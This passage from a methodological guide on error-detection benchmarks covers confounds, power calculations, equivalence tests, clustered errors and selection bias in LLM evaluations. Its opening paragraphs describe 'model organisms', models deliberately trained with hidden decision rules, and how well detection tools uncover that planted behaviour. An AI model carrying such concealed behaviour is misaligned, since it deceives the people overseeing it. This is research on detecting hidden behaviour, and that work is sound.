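Another option is to train or prompt a classifier to tell altered material from original material. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used this approach on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test whether their tools uncover a known hidden behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave a language model some labelled examples of reasoning from the altered and original models, then asked it to identify the source of further examples. Accuracy near 50% meant that it could not tell them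 apart.

They applied this check to 80 models that another group had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model, the naturalness of their reasoning averaged 46.7%. The rate of the planted behaviour does not reveal such damage. In one pair of models with the same rate of about 71%, one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Such damage can also distort tests of the tools. Across 19 model organisms, one tool tended to uncover the planted behaviour more easily when the model's reasoning was more natural (a correlation of 0.58).

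A classifier can find patterns across many items that no human rater would notice, but it doesn't show whether a difference would seem odd to a person or affect a particular detector. Because a classifier also uses only the text, Wang and colleagues separately checked the models' internal activity and found that training on synthetic documents could leave clues there about the planted behaviour. Human ratings and a text classifier would therefore not be enough for a benchmark that tests probes.

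## Deciding whether the difference survives the controls

In the running example, the gap between additions and deletions depends on the controls applied. It is 30 points on all the items, 22 after matching on length, and 12 after matching on salience as well. Subtracting the judge's response to harmless edits from the gap on all the items leaves 17 points. Before drawing a conclusion, the builder has to work out how uncertain these figures are and whether the items behind them are independent.

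### Subtracting each class's false-alarm rate

Each class needs its own false-alarm rate, measured on controls that resemble the flawed items. In the running example, the judge flagged 35% of the harmless additions and 22% of the harmless deletions. Subtracting those rates from the detection rates of 74% and 62% in the fully matched subset leaves 39 and 40 points, so the gap seems to disappear.

But the builder never matched these controls on length or salience. If the judge flags harmless additions partly because they make a summary longer, matching the flawed items on length has already removed some of that effect, and subtracting the full 35% removes that part again. The builder should match the controls in the same way as the flawed items and remeasure both rates. The corrected gap also combines four uncertain rates, so its 95% interval runs from about −20 to 18 points.

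### Wrong and missing entries in answer keys

Chen and colleagues had models repair answer keys with two wrong entries added or two right ones deleted. They also measured false alarms on the correct versions of the same keys. Their 240 synonym keys came from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. They counted an error as caught only if the model named the added or deleted word.

| Model | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Words removed per correct key | Words added per correct key |
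|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong entries about six or seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing entries, but it also added more than five words to the average correct key. Chen and colleagues conclude that it was adding words indiscriminately.

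The last two columns are counts per key, so they can't be subtracted from the detection rates, but they suggest that some wrong entries were caught by chance. The 7B model removed about two words from each correct key. Removing two words at random from a key with five right and two wrong entries would catch 29% of the wrong ones, while adding two random English words would almost never restore a missing entry.

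Chen and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the synonym keys and on 114 keys that followed a mechanical rule. For the mechanical keys, the model was given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and the key was supposed to list every word that fit the rule.

| Type of key | Error | Caught | False alarms on correct keys | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
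| Mechanical rule | Wrong entry | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30.3 (21.5 to 39.5) |
| Mechanical rule | Missing entry | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9.2 (−1.3 to 19.7) |
| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 85.8% | 65.4% | 20.4 (13.3 to 27.3) |
| Synonyms | Missing entry | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 (−33.7 to −20.8) |

Chen and colleagues describe the raw detection rates as nearly symmetric because GPT-5.1 caught wrong entries only about 1.5 times as often as missing ones. But the raw difference is still about 30 percentage points for both types of key. Under the mechanical rule, the model's detection rate for missing entries is indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate, so subtracting the false-alarm rate leaves no clear evidence that the model detects missing entries.

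An earlier run of the same test gave differences of 28 points for wrong entries and 4 for missing ones under the mechanical rule, and −26 for missing synonyms. The ratio between the two mechanical figures was about 7 in that run and 3 in the other, although neither figure changed by more than about 5 points between runs.

However, the two rates count different events. The model caught an error only if it named a particular word, but the false-alarm rate appears to count any removal or addition. A model that added one unsuitable word to every key and never restored a deleted word would score −100 points. The −27 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 was worse than chance at finding missing synonyms. A fairer comparison would count the same event in both conditions, such as any addition to a key, whether or not a word was missing.

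The mechanical keys control for gaps in WordNet, which omits some genuine synonyms. Because of those gaps, some of the "false" additions to the synonym keys may have been right. Under a mechanical rule, every addition to a correct key is wrong, and the model can find a missing word by checking 15 candidates. GPT-5.1 still did better on wrong entries, both before and after subtraction, so gaps in WordNet can't fully explain the result.

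Repeating a comparison with a second construction rules out only the flaws that the two constructions do not share. Both used the same model, instructions and scoring rule, so the mismatch between detections and false alarms affects both.

### How many matched items are enough

In the running example, the fully matched subset has 60 items per class, and its 12-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to 29 points. This interval is too wide to tell whether the gap survived the matching.

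The subset was too small to settle the question. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. The number of items needed per class is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_D(1-p_D)]}{(p_A - p_D)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_D$ are the detection rates for additions and deletions. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With rates of 74% and 62%, this gives

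$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.192 + 0.236)}{0.12^2} \approx 233$$

With 60 items per class, the power to detect a 12-point gap is only about 30%. The true gap would have to be about 24 points for the power to reach 80%. Matching kept 60 of every 200 items, so a builder who made more items of the same kind would need nearly 780 per class before matching to detect a 12-point gap with 80% power.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating power before running an evaluation. The builder has no observed gap at that stage, so should use the smallest gap that would matter in the formula. With similar detection rates, a gap of 10 points requires about 340 items per class.

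The builder can reduce this number by deleting and falsifying the same fact in two copies of a summary. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also applies to two errors in the same summary:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_D^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_D}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts on the two errors. If $r$ is 0.5, about 117 pairs are enough to detect a 12-point gap. McNemar's test suits these pairs because it uses only those in which the judge catches one error and misses the other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides the test in a free software library.

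Asking the judge about each item several times and averaging its answers also helps, although the extra answers do not count as extra items. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per item reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The usual intervals can also be too narrow for small samples, because they rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations with 100 items that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

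The choice makes little difference to the running example, where combining two Wilson intervals gives a range of −5 to 28 points. It matters more for rates near 0% or 100%. If the judge caught all 60 deletions, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

To show that a gap is negligible, the builder needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result does not show that the gap is absent. The builder first sets a margin, the largest gap in either direction that would not matter for the claim, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The gap counts as negligible only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

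With a margin of 10 points, the fully matched subset fails the test because its 90% interval, about −2 to 26, extends beyond the margin. Even if the true gap were zero, the builder would need about 370 items per class for an 80% chance of passing.

Han and colleagues set a margin of 0.1 AUC for one of ChainCheck's follow-up controls. They suspected that passage titles revealed which chains were broken, so they replaced every title with a placeholder. On 278 cases, this changed the untrained judge's chain effect by −0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.022. The interval lies inside the margin, but it was calculated as if the cases were independent, and many of them shared documents.

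Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference between two sets of items for evidence that the sets match. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, surveyed 86 articles from *Brain & Language* that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants. In 58 of them, the researchers had run significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 they had treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

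A significance test can miss a large imbalance. With 60 summaries per class and a standard deviation of 25 words, an average difference of 8 words is not significant. Yet that difference is 0.32 standard deviations, more than three times the usual limit of 0.10.

The test also doesn't show whether the difference in length affected the judge's verdicts, which is what the builder needs to know. It concerns all the summaries the builder could have made, but the builder already knows the exact lengths of the ones in the benchmark. If the flagging rate rises by half a percentage point with each extra word, for example, a difference of 8 words accounts for 4 points of the gap. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the sets as closely as is practical, describing the remaining differences and including the confounds in the final statistical model.

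Ratings of salience and naturalness, unlike length, are estimates from a few people, so an equivalence test is more appropriate. For example, the realism ratings in IdeaAMBIG differed by 2 points between real and synthetic items. With a standard error of up to 5 points, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to 10. The items would pass with an equivalence margin of 15 points but fail with a margin of 5.

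### Items that share a source

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Items made from the same article may not be, because a difficult article can cause the judge to miss every error in its summaries. If each source supplies $m$ items and the verdicts on them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the detection rate is multiplied by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

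Suppose the 60 additions come from 20 articles and the 60 deletions from 20 others, with three items per article and a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same article. The design effect is 1.6, so the standard error of the gap rises from 8.4 to 10.7 points and the interval around the gap widens to about −9 to 33. Reaching 80% power then takes about 370 items per class instead of 233. If each article instead supplies equal numbers of additions and deletions, some of the shared difficulty cancels out when the builder subtracts one detection rate from the other.

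*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Guang Qiu, 2026) measures how much a model's score varies when test problems share a source. For 100 mathematics problems generated from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same code repository had much less in common than problems from the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

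The usual remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each source. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that these were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. The cluster bootstrap, a related method, repeatedly resamples whole sources. Both methods need enough sources to work well. In Guang Qiu's study, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two repositories. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised these rates to between 93% and 98%.

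Counting the sources can be misleading when one of them supplies most of the items. The effective number of groups allows for this:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_g n_g\right)^2}{\sum_g n_g^2}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of items in group $g$. Twenty groups of equal size give a value of 20, and unequal groups give a lower one.

One of ChainCheck's datasets had 436 cases in 30 groups, with cases in the same group if shared documents linked them. The largest group held 76.1% of the cases, or about 332. If the other 104 cases were spread evenly over the remaining 29 groups, the effective number would be

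$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{436^2}{332^2 + 29 \times 3.6^2} \approx 1.7$$

The effective number of independent cases would be even lower if the cases were spread less evenly across groups. If all the cases in a group always got the same verdict, the 436 cases would provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. They would provide more if the correlation within groups were weaker, but there are too few groups to estimate how much more.

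Han and colleagues call a clustered interval informative only if no group holds more than half the cases, the effective number of groups is at least 20, and each part of the data has at least 20 groups. They added the last two conditions after their first clustered analysis.

Han and colleagues' MuSiQue confirmation set narrowly failed this rule, with 220 cases and an effective number of 18.2. For cases with real names, the interval for the untrained judge's selectivity was 0.025 to 0.262 with cases treated as independent and −0.089 to 0.341 with grouping taken into account. They treat the wider interval as inconclusive, not as a refutation.

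The effective number also depends on how a group is defined. Grouping the same MuSiQue cases by passage title lowers it from 18.2 to 2.0. An early version of ChainCheck took the group label from the wrong part of an identifier and found 120 groups in the MuSiQue data instead of 18,534.

### Fixing the criteria and correcting for many tests

A builder who runs enough controls will probably find one that supports the preferred conclusion. Before scoring any items, the builder should therefore write down the main comparison, the matching tolerances, the equivalence margin and the rule for grouping items by source. If a rule has to change, the builder should report it. Han and colleagues, for example, found that some of their HotpotQA cases overlapped with earlier data, so they tightened the eligibility rule before seeing any scores and disclosed the change.

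Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and Han and colleagues used it when they tested 11 systems. Holm's method is less strict. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

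Chandrahas applies the correction to every comparison the researcher made, including unreported ones. One example uses nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

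A correction for multiple testing is needed when the claim is that the gap survives at least one control, because each additional test makes that claim easier to establish. No correction is needed when the claim is that the gap survives every control, since every test must succeed and adding tests makes this harder.

In the running example, the p-values are about 0.003 after matching on length, 0.008 after subtracting the response to harmless edits, and 0.16 after matching on length and salience. The first two fall below Holm's thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025, but the third does not meet its threshold. The builder can claim only that the gap survives the first two controls.

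### A decision table

The table assumes the builder fixed a 10-point margin in advance. The running example's fully matched gap is undecided because its interval includes zero and extends well past 10 points.

| Result after the controls | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely above 10 points under every control | A sizeable gap remains that the tested confounds do not explain | Report its size and consider confounds that the controls did not cover |
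| The 95% interval includes 10 points but not zero | A gap remains, but it may be negligible | Report the interval, and add items if the size matters |
| The 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 points | Any remaining gap is negligible for the matched items | Drop the claim that the classes differ at equal length and salience |
| The 95% interval includes zero and extends past 10 points | Undecided | Add matched items, or plant both errors in the same fact |
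| The gap survives matching but is negligible after subtracting false alarms from matched controls | The judge responds to the kind of edit | Change the edits so that both classes leave similar traces |
| Two ways of constructing the items give clearly different gaps | The gap depends on the construction | Report the gaps separately and look for the cause |
| The effective number of groups is very low | No verdict, even if the interval is narrow | Add items from new sources |

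## Confounds that remain after matching and validation

A gap that remains after matching, edit-only controls and human ratings can still be caused by a confound that none of them measured. Some of these confounds are unrecorded features of the texts. Others come from how the builder made and selected the items, which may not be apparent from the finished benchmark.

### Features that nobody measured

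Matching balances the features the builder measured, but balances others only by luck. In Mittal and Arike's mathematics solutions, for example, the caught and missed errors were almost the same length, but the caught ones contained many more symbols.

The builder can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose the feature raises the judge's flagging rate by $\gamma$ in both classes, and occurs in a share $q_A$ of the additions and $q_D$ of the deletions. Its contribution to the gap is

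$$\gamma\,(q_A - q_D)$$

In the running example, 12 points remained after matching on length and salience. To explain all 12, a feature present in 70% of the additions and 30% of the deletions would have to raise the flagging rate by 30 points. That is twice the effect of adding a harmless true sentence, so a single such feature seems unlikely. Several weaker features could together explain the 12 points, however.

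Random assignment balances many features without the builder having to measure them. The builder chooses one fact in each summary and then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it or falsify it. Apart from chance differences, the deleted and falsified facts will be alike in importance, position, topic and every other feature fixed before the edit. This works only if the builder keeps to the result of the toss, even when a fact is awkward to delete. Randomisation also can't balance features that the edit creates, such as a shorter text or an odd phrase.

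### Wording that sounds natural but is less probable

Human raters notice odd sentences, but a language model can also respond to small differences in probability. Suppose a summary says that talks lasted "four" days, and the benchmark builder changes "four" to "six". If a model gives "four" a probability of 0.20 and "six" a probability of 0.05, the edit adds log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits of surprisal, even though both sentences read well.

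Over many items, such differences become a usable clue. Suppose the flawed twin has 2 bits more surprisal on average, and the difference is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 3 bits. A program that always picks the less probable twin as the flawed one then gets a pair AUC of about 0.75 without seeing the article.

The clue was much stronger for ChainCheck's passage-by-passage scorer, although people might have noticed those swapped names too.

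The builder can check for this problem by computing the same kind of score for items that human raters have approved, using models from more than one family. Generating several false values and choosing one about as probable as the true value weakens the clue. This can't always remove the clue, because learning a fact can itself make a model assign low probability to false statements about it. Requiring a full match in probability would leave only errors about facts the model hasn't learned.

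### The errors that construction leaves out

Some errors are hard to plant, so a finished benchmark contains the ones that were easy enough to make. Fox and colleagues tried to remove 126 facts completely from clinical notes, and 71 of the results (56%) passed their checks. They also made 151 partial removals, which deliberately left a trace of the fact, and 114 of these (75%) passed.

Of the 55 rejected complete removals, 29 still contained some of the fact, 28 no longer read naturally, 18 had lost other facts, and 15 had lost text that did not state the target fact. Some failed for more than one reason. The failures arose partly because some targets combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history. The researchers excluded the failures instead of repairing them.

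The surviving complete removals therefore favour facts that a note states only once, but notes often repeat important facts. Among the details that the researchers had marked as easy for an AI note-taker to get wrong, the notes stated 52% of the critical ones and 61% of the supporting ones in more than one place. A benchmark made only of complete removals would contain too few of these repeated facts and would look easier as a result, because judges did worst when a restatement survived.

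In the running example, suppose 68% of facts appear once in a summary and 32% appear more than once. Suppose also that the judge detects 50% of omissions of single-mention facts but only 20% of omissions of repeated facts, where the main statement is removed and another mention remains. Its overall detection rate would be 0.68 × 50% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 40%, while a benchmark of only single-mention facts would give 50%.

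When the note still restates the deleted information, whether the deletion counts as an omission depends on the benchmark's purpose. In 55 of Fox and colleagues' 61 such pairs, the restatement was under a different heading from the deleted statement, so a doctor who looked only in the usual place would miss it. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where a doctor reading the whole note could still find it.

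The acceptance rules also shape the benchmark. In an earlier build, the researchers' first limits on edit size rejected 210 of 411 pairs, and the looser limits they adopted rejected 97. The choice of limits therefore determined whether more than a hundred pairs were accepted. Builders can reduce the problem by targeting single facts, keeping partial removals as a separate group, and comparing the importance and repetition of rejected and accepted facts.

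### Classes that come from different builds

Benchmarks often grow in stages, and some classes may gain more new items than others. All 202 commissions in Fox and colleagues' evaluation set came from an earlier build, while 185 of the 293 omissions were new. A program created the new omissions by deleting the exact passages that stated a fact, whereas for most of the older omissions a language model had rewritten the note.

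To see whether this affected the gap between commissions and omissions, the researchers repeated their comparison using only the 185 new omissions. The best judge's pair AUC on omissions fell from 0.634 for all 293 to 0.610 for the new ones, so the gap widened from 0.305 to 0.329. These scores imply a pair AUC of about 0.675 for the other 108.

| | Earlier build | New build |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 0.939 (202 pairs) | No pairs |
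| Omissions | about 0.675 (108 pairs) | 0.610 (185 pairs) |

Restricting the omissions to new ones rules out the possibility that unusually difficult older omissions created the gap. It can't show how judges would score on newly built commissions. It also completely confounds item type with age, because all the remaining omissions are new, while all the commissions are old.

The first column offers a better comparison because both classes come from the same earlier build. The gap there is about 0.26, so most of it remains. A flaw in the earlier procedure could still have made commissions conspicuous without affecting omissions. Fox and colleagues also acknowledge that slicing the data cannot exclude an effect of the build on both classes at once.

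The widening may have little to do with the build. About 84% of the older omissions were critical, compared with 32% of the new ones, and judges found critical omissions easier. Weighting the judge's average score for each severity grade by the mix of grades in each set gives about 0.67 for the older omissions and 0.61 for the new ones, almost exactly the observed scores. This doesn't prove that severity was the cause, since those averages come from the same pairs.

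Unlike the missing cell in ChainCheck, the empty cell here is one the builder could fill, by making commissions with the new procedure. If the judge scored about 0.9 on 100 of them, the standard error would be only about 0.03.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones even when both are valid. In Mahmud's hardware test, models missed three times as many real bugs as planted ones. The contrast was greater for the database-query system in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, which withheld natural wrong answers only 8 percentage points more often than correct ones. It withheld answers with planted errors more often than unaltered answers by 60 to 65 points for the four kinds of error that fixed rules checked, and by 37 to 48 points for the four that a language-model judge checked.

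One likely reason is that the researchers planted the eight kinds of error that the system's checks were designed to catch. A natural error may instead be a valid query that answers a different question than the user asked. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation. A language model had labelled the natural answers right or wrong, and a rebuilt version of it changed 132 of the 1,430 labels, but the system's score separated right answers from wrong ones about equally badly with either set (AUCs of 0.624 and 0.631).

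Fox and colleagues also tested their best judge on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors that physicians had labelled. The judge's pair AUC was 0.827 on 156 of these errors, compared with 0.939 on the planted commissions. The difference may arise because the planted errors are artificial. But MEDEC also has no consultation transcripts, so the judge had to recognise a wrong statement from medical knowledge alone, which is a different and possibly harder task.

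For omissions, they used 261 notes written by three commercial AI note-taking products. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The researchers tested the best of the eight simple judges and two more elaborate methods: a pipeline that lists the facts in the transcript and checks the note for each, and a single prompt that tells a model to do the same. The table shows the share of notes each flagged.

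| Judge | Planted omission | Clean note | Real note, confirmed omission | Real note, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-checking pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single fact-checking prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection was higher on the real notes than on the benchmark, which does not fit a simple rule that planted errors are easier to detect. But false alarms also rose, to more than seven times their benchmark rate for the two elaborate methods. Real notes tend to omit several facts. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, against 1.1 in the benchmark, so a judge could flag a note for a different omission from the one the panel had confirmed. In 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline correctly flagged, it identified the confirmed fact, according to a rough comparison of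 the wording.

The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because a note with nothing found may still be incomplete. In a separate experiment on the real notes, changing the standard raised the share with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%. The results show that a threshold set on planted errors can fail in practice, but not whether the planted omissions were easier to detect than real ones.

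Planted errors may differ in style from real errors of the same type. For *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of errors in Chinese professional writing, two annotators judged whether 200 constructed errors and 200 real ones looked natural or artificial. Each group had 50 errors of each of four types. Each annotator judged 71.5% of the constructed errors natural, compared with 89.5% of the real ones for the first annotator and 79.5% for the second. The first annotator's 18-point difference is well beyond chance, while the second's 8-point difference is borderline.

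*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether planted errors cover the natural ones. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning just before its first mistake, generated 10,000 artificial errors for that point and looked for the model's own mistake among them. Nearly all the models' mistakes appeared at least once. This test is lenient, because an error the generator makes once in 2,000 attempts would almost always appear in 10,000.

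The generator also gave the exact mistakes a probability above 15% in 70% of the Qwen2.5 cases and 30% of the Gemma 3 cases. Even so, training on the artificial errors failed to teach the models to correct themselves. That result is about training, not detection, but it is a reason to test detectors on natural errors even when the planted ones look similar.

A random sample of about 100 natural errors is enough to estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, but it is hard to find those errors without bias. If the builder searches with the judge under test, the sample will contain only errors that judge can detect. Panels of humans or models also favour some kinds of error over others. The panel behind Fox and colleagues' real notes confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of those suspicions were no doubt mistaken, but a panel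 that requires clear evidence will also tend to reject genuine omissions.

### Items written by language models

Language models can write test items that people accept as valid but that are too easy for other models. Researchers tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two reading-comprehension benchmarks that test reasoning about negation and quantities, respectively. The model wrote questions and edited existing material, for example by removing a negation from a passage.

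Annotators with experience in language research often rated the generated material as highly as the original. They judged 77.4% of the generated CondaQA paraphrases valid, compared with 64.5% of the human ones. For DROP questions, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 31 or 32 items, which would be too small to show that the generated items were better.

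The researchers then tested seven models from six families on both versions. Models from four of the families scored higher on the generated material throughout. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the human version of CondaQA but, like the others, scored higher on the generated version of DROP. The advantage was therefore not limited to GPT-4-Turbo's family. The models also ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA, so a builder could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

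The reason the generated items were easier is less clear. The human-written questions in CondaQA were considerably longer and may also have been more varied. The generated questions had to pass a validity check, and at least two of three people had to agree on the answer. These filters may have removed hard questions along with ambiguous ones.

A gap between two classes of error is especially open to confounding if a model wrote one class and a person or a simple program made the other. In the running example, a language model might write the false additions while a program deletes sentences. If a second model from another family wrote half of the additions, the results would show whether the gap depends on the writer. A small set written by people would help reveal weaknesses that both models share.

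### Items chosen because a model failed on them

Builders sometimes make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that a particular model gets wrong. This penalises that model and any others that make similar mistakes. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the 200 questions that A gets wrong, B also gets 100 wrong, while C, which is closely related to A, gets 160 wrong. On those 200 questions A scores 0%, B 50% and C 20%, although all three are equally accurate on the full set.

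In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models on two language-inference tasks and two tests of common sense. They partly trained one model on a task and used its internal representations of the items to train many simple classifiers. They then removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few items qualified for removal. They tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

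Stronger filtering models left harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test set, but none exceeded 45% after the researchers filtered it with one of the strongest models. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers filtered with an earlier copy of that model, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

The rankings also changed when an unrelated model did the filtering. Some of this was noise, because most models scored between 35% and 45% on the hardest language-inference sets, so a few answers could change their order. The items that survived filtering were also more likely to have labels that the original annotators had disputed, so a model could lose points for giving a reasonable answer.

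Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness when people wrote questions specifically to defeat a model. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance while most other models scored about at chance. Writers had targeted only two of the tested models, so the evidence is weaker than for filtering. All the models are old and small by current standards, but selecting questions that a model gets wrong lowers its score whatever its size.

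The practice continues in tests of error detection. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) selected 319 medical questions so that a version of GPT-4 had answered 255 wrongly and 64 correctly, the result expected from guessing among five options. The selection therefore determined that model's score on the set. For 97 of the questions, neither of the two clinicians who checked them chose the official answer, which fits the earlier finding about disputed labels. Without a comparison with unselected questions, it is unclear how much the selection contributed to this disagreement.

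Knowing how the items were selected may also have changed how people judged them. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on the set. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while agreement with the official answers rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians, taken together, hardly changed. The evidence is modest (p-values of 0.037 and 0.034), but hiding the selection rule from raters has no downside.

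The same collection includes 325 programs in which GPT-4 planted a bug and then failed to find it. People wrote the 325 correct programs, which came from a different set of problems. Besides the bug, the flawed and correct programs therefore differ in who last edited them and possibly in how hard the problems are.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for a benchmark of questions chosen for how strongly they bring out bias. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers varied the score a question needed for inclusion from 1.25 to 3, or when they kept any question on which at least one of the tested models passed the cutoff. However, sets that differ only in their cutoff share many questions, so similar rankings are partly to be expected.

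Selecting items with several unrelated models spreads the penalty across them but still favours items with disputed labels. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring difficulty with the models used for selection. The builder can also keep a random sample of items from before selection. If the gap between omissions and commissions is very different in that sample, selection has changed it.

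### What a benchmark report should disclose

Many of these problems can't be seen in the finished items, so readers depend on the builder's records. Fox and colleagues set a useful example by recording the source of every pair and listing each rejected pair with the checks it failed. Without those records, nobody could have distinguished the older omissions from the new ones.

| Subject | What to disclose |
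|---|---|
| Features | Which features the builder matched, how well the others balance, and how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to explain the gap |
| Probability | How well a language model's probability scores separate flawed from clean items without the source text |
| Rejected items | How many items of each class the builder attempted and kept, and why the others failed |
| Origin | Which person, program or model made each item, with which procedure and when |
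| Natural errors | How the builder found them, how many there are, and the detection and false-alarm rates on natural and planted items |
| Selection | Which models' failures decided what stayed, how many items went, and the results on an unselected sample |
| Error mix | How many errors each item contains, how common each type is in use, and whether severity grades mean the same across types |
| Human checks | What the raters knew about the edits, the models' answers and the selection |

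*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants four types of error in scientific papers and grades each error as subtle, clear or blatant. It warns that the grades are comparable only within a type, so a subtle mathematical error may be much harder to find than a subtle citation error. Matching the types on these grades would therefore not make them equally conspicuous. The paper also states that the mix of planted errors may differ from the mix that occurs naturally.

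*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) offers a longer checklist, a register of ways benchmarks fail, and advises builders to start from it when their results will inform real decisions. Its compilers added to the register as they examined one benchmark after another, and they warn that it may cover the problems of the earlier benchmarks more fully. Builders who use an unusual kind of edit will probably need to add entries.
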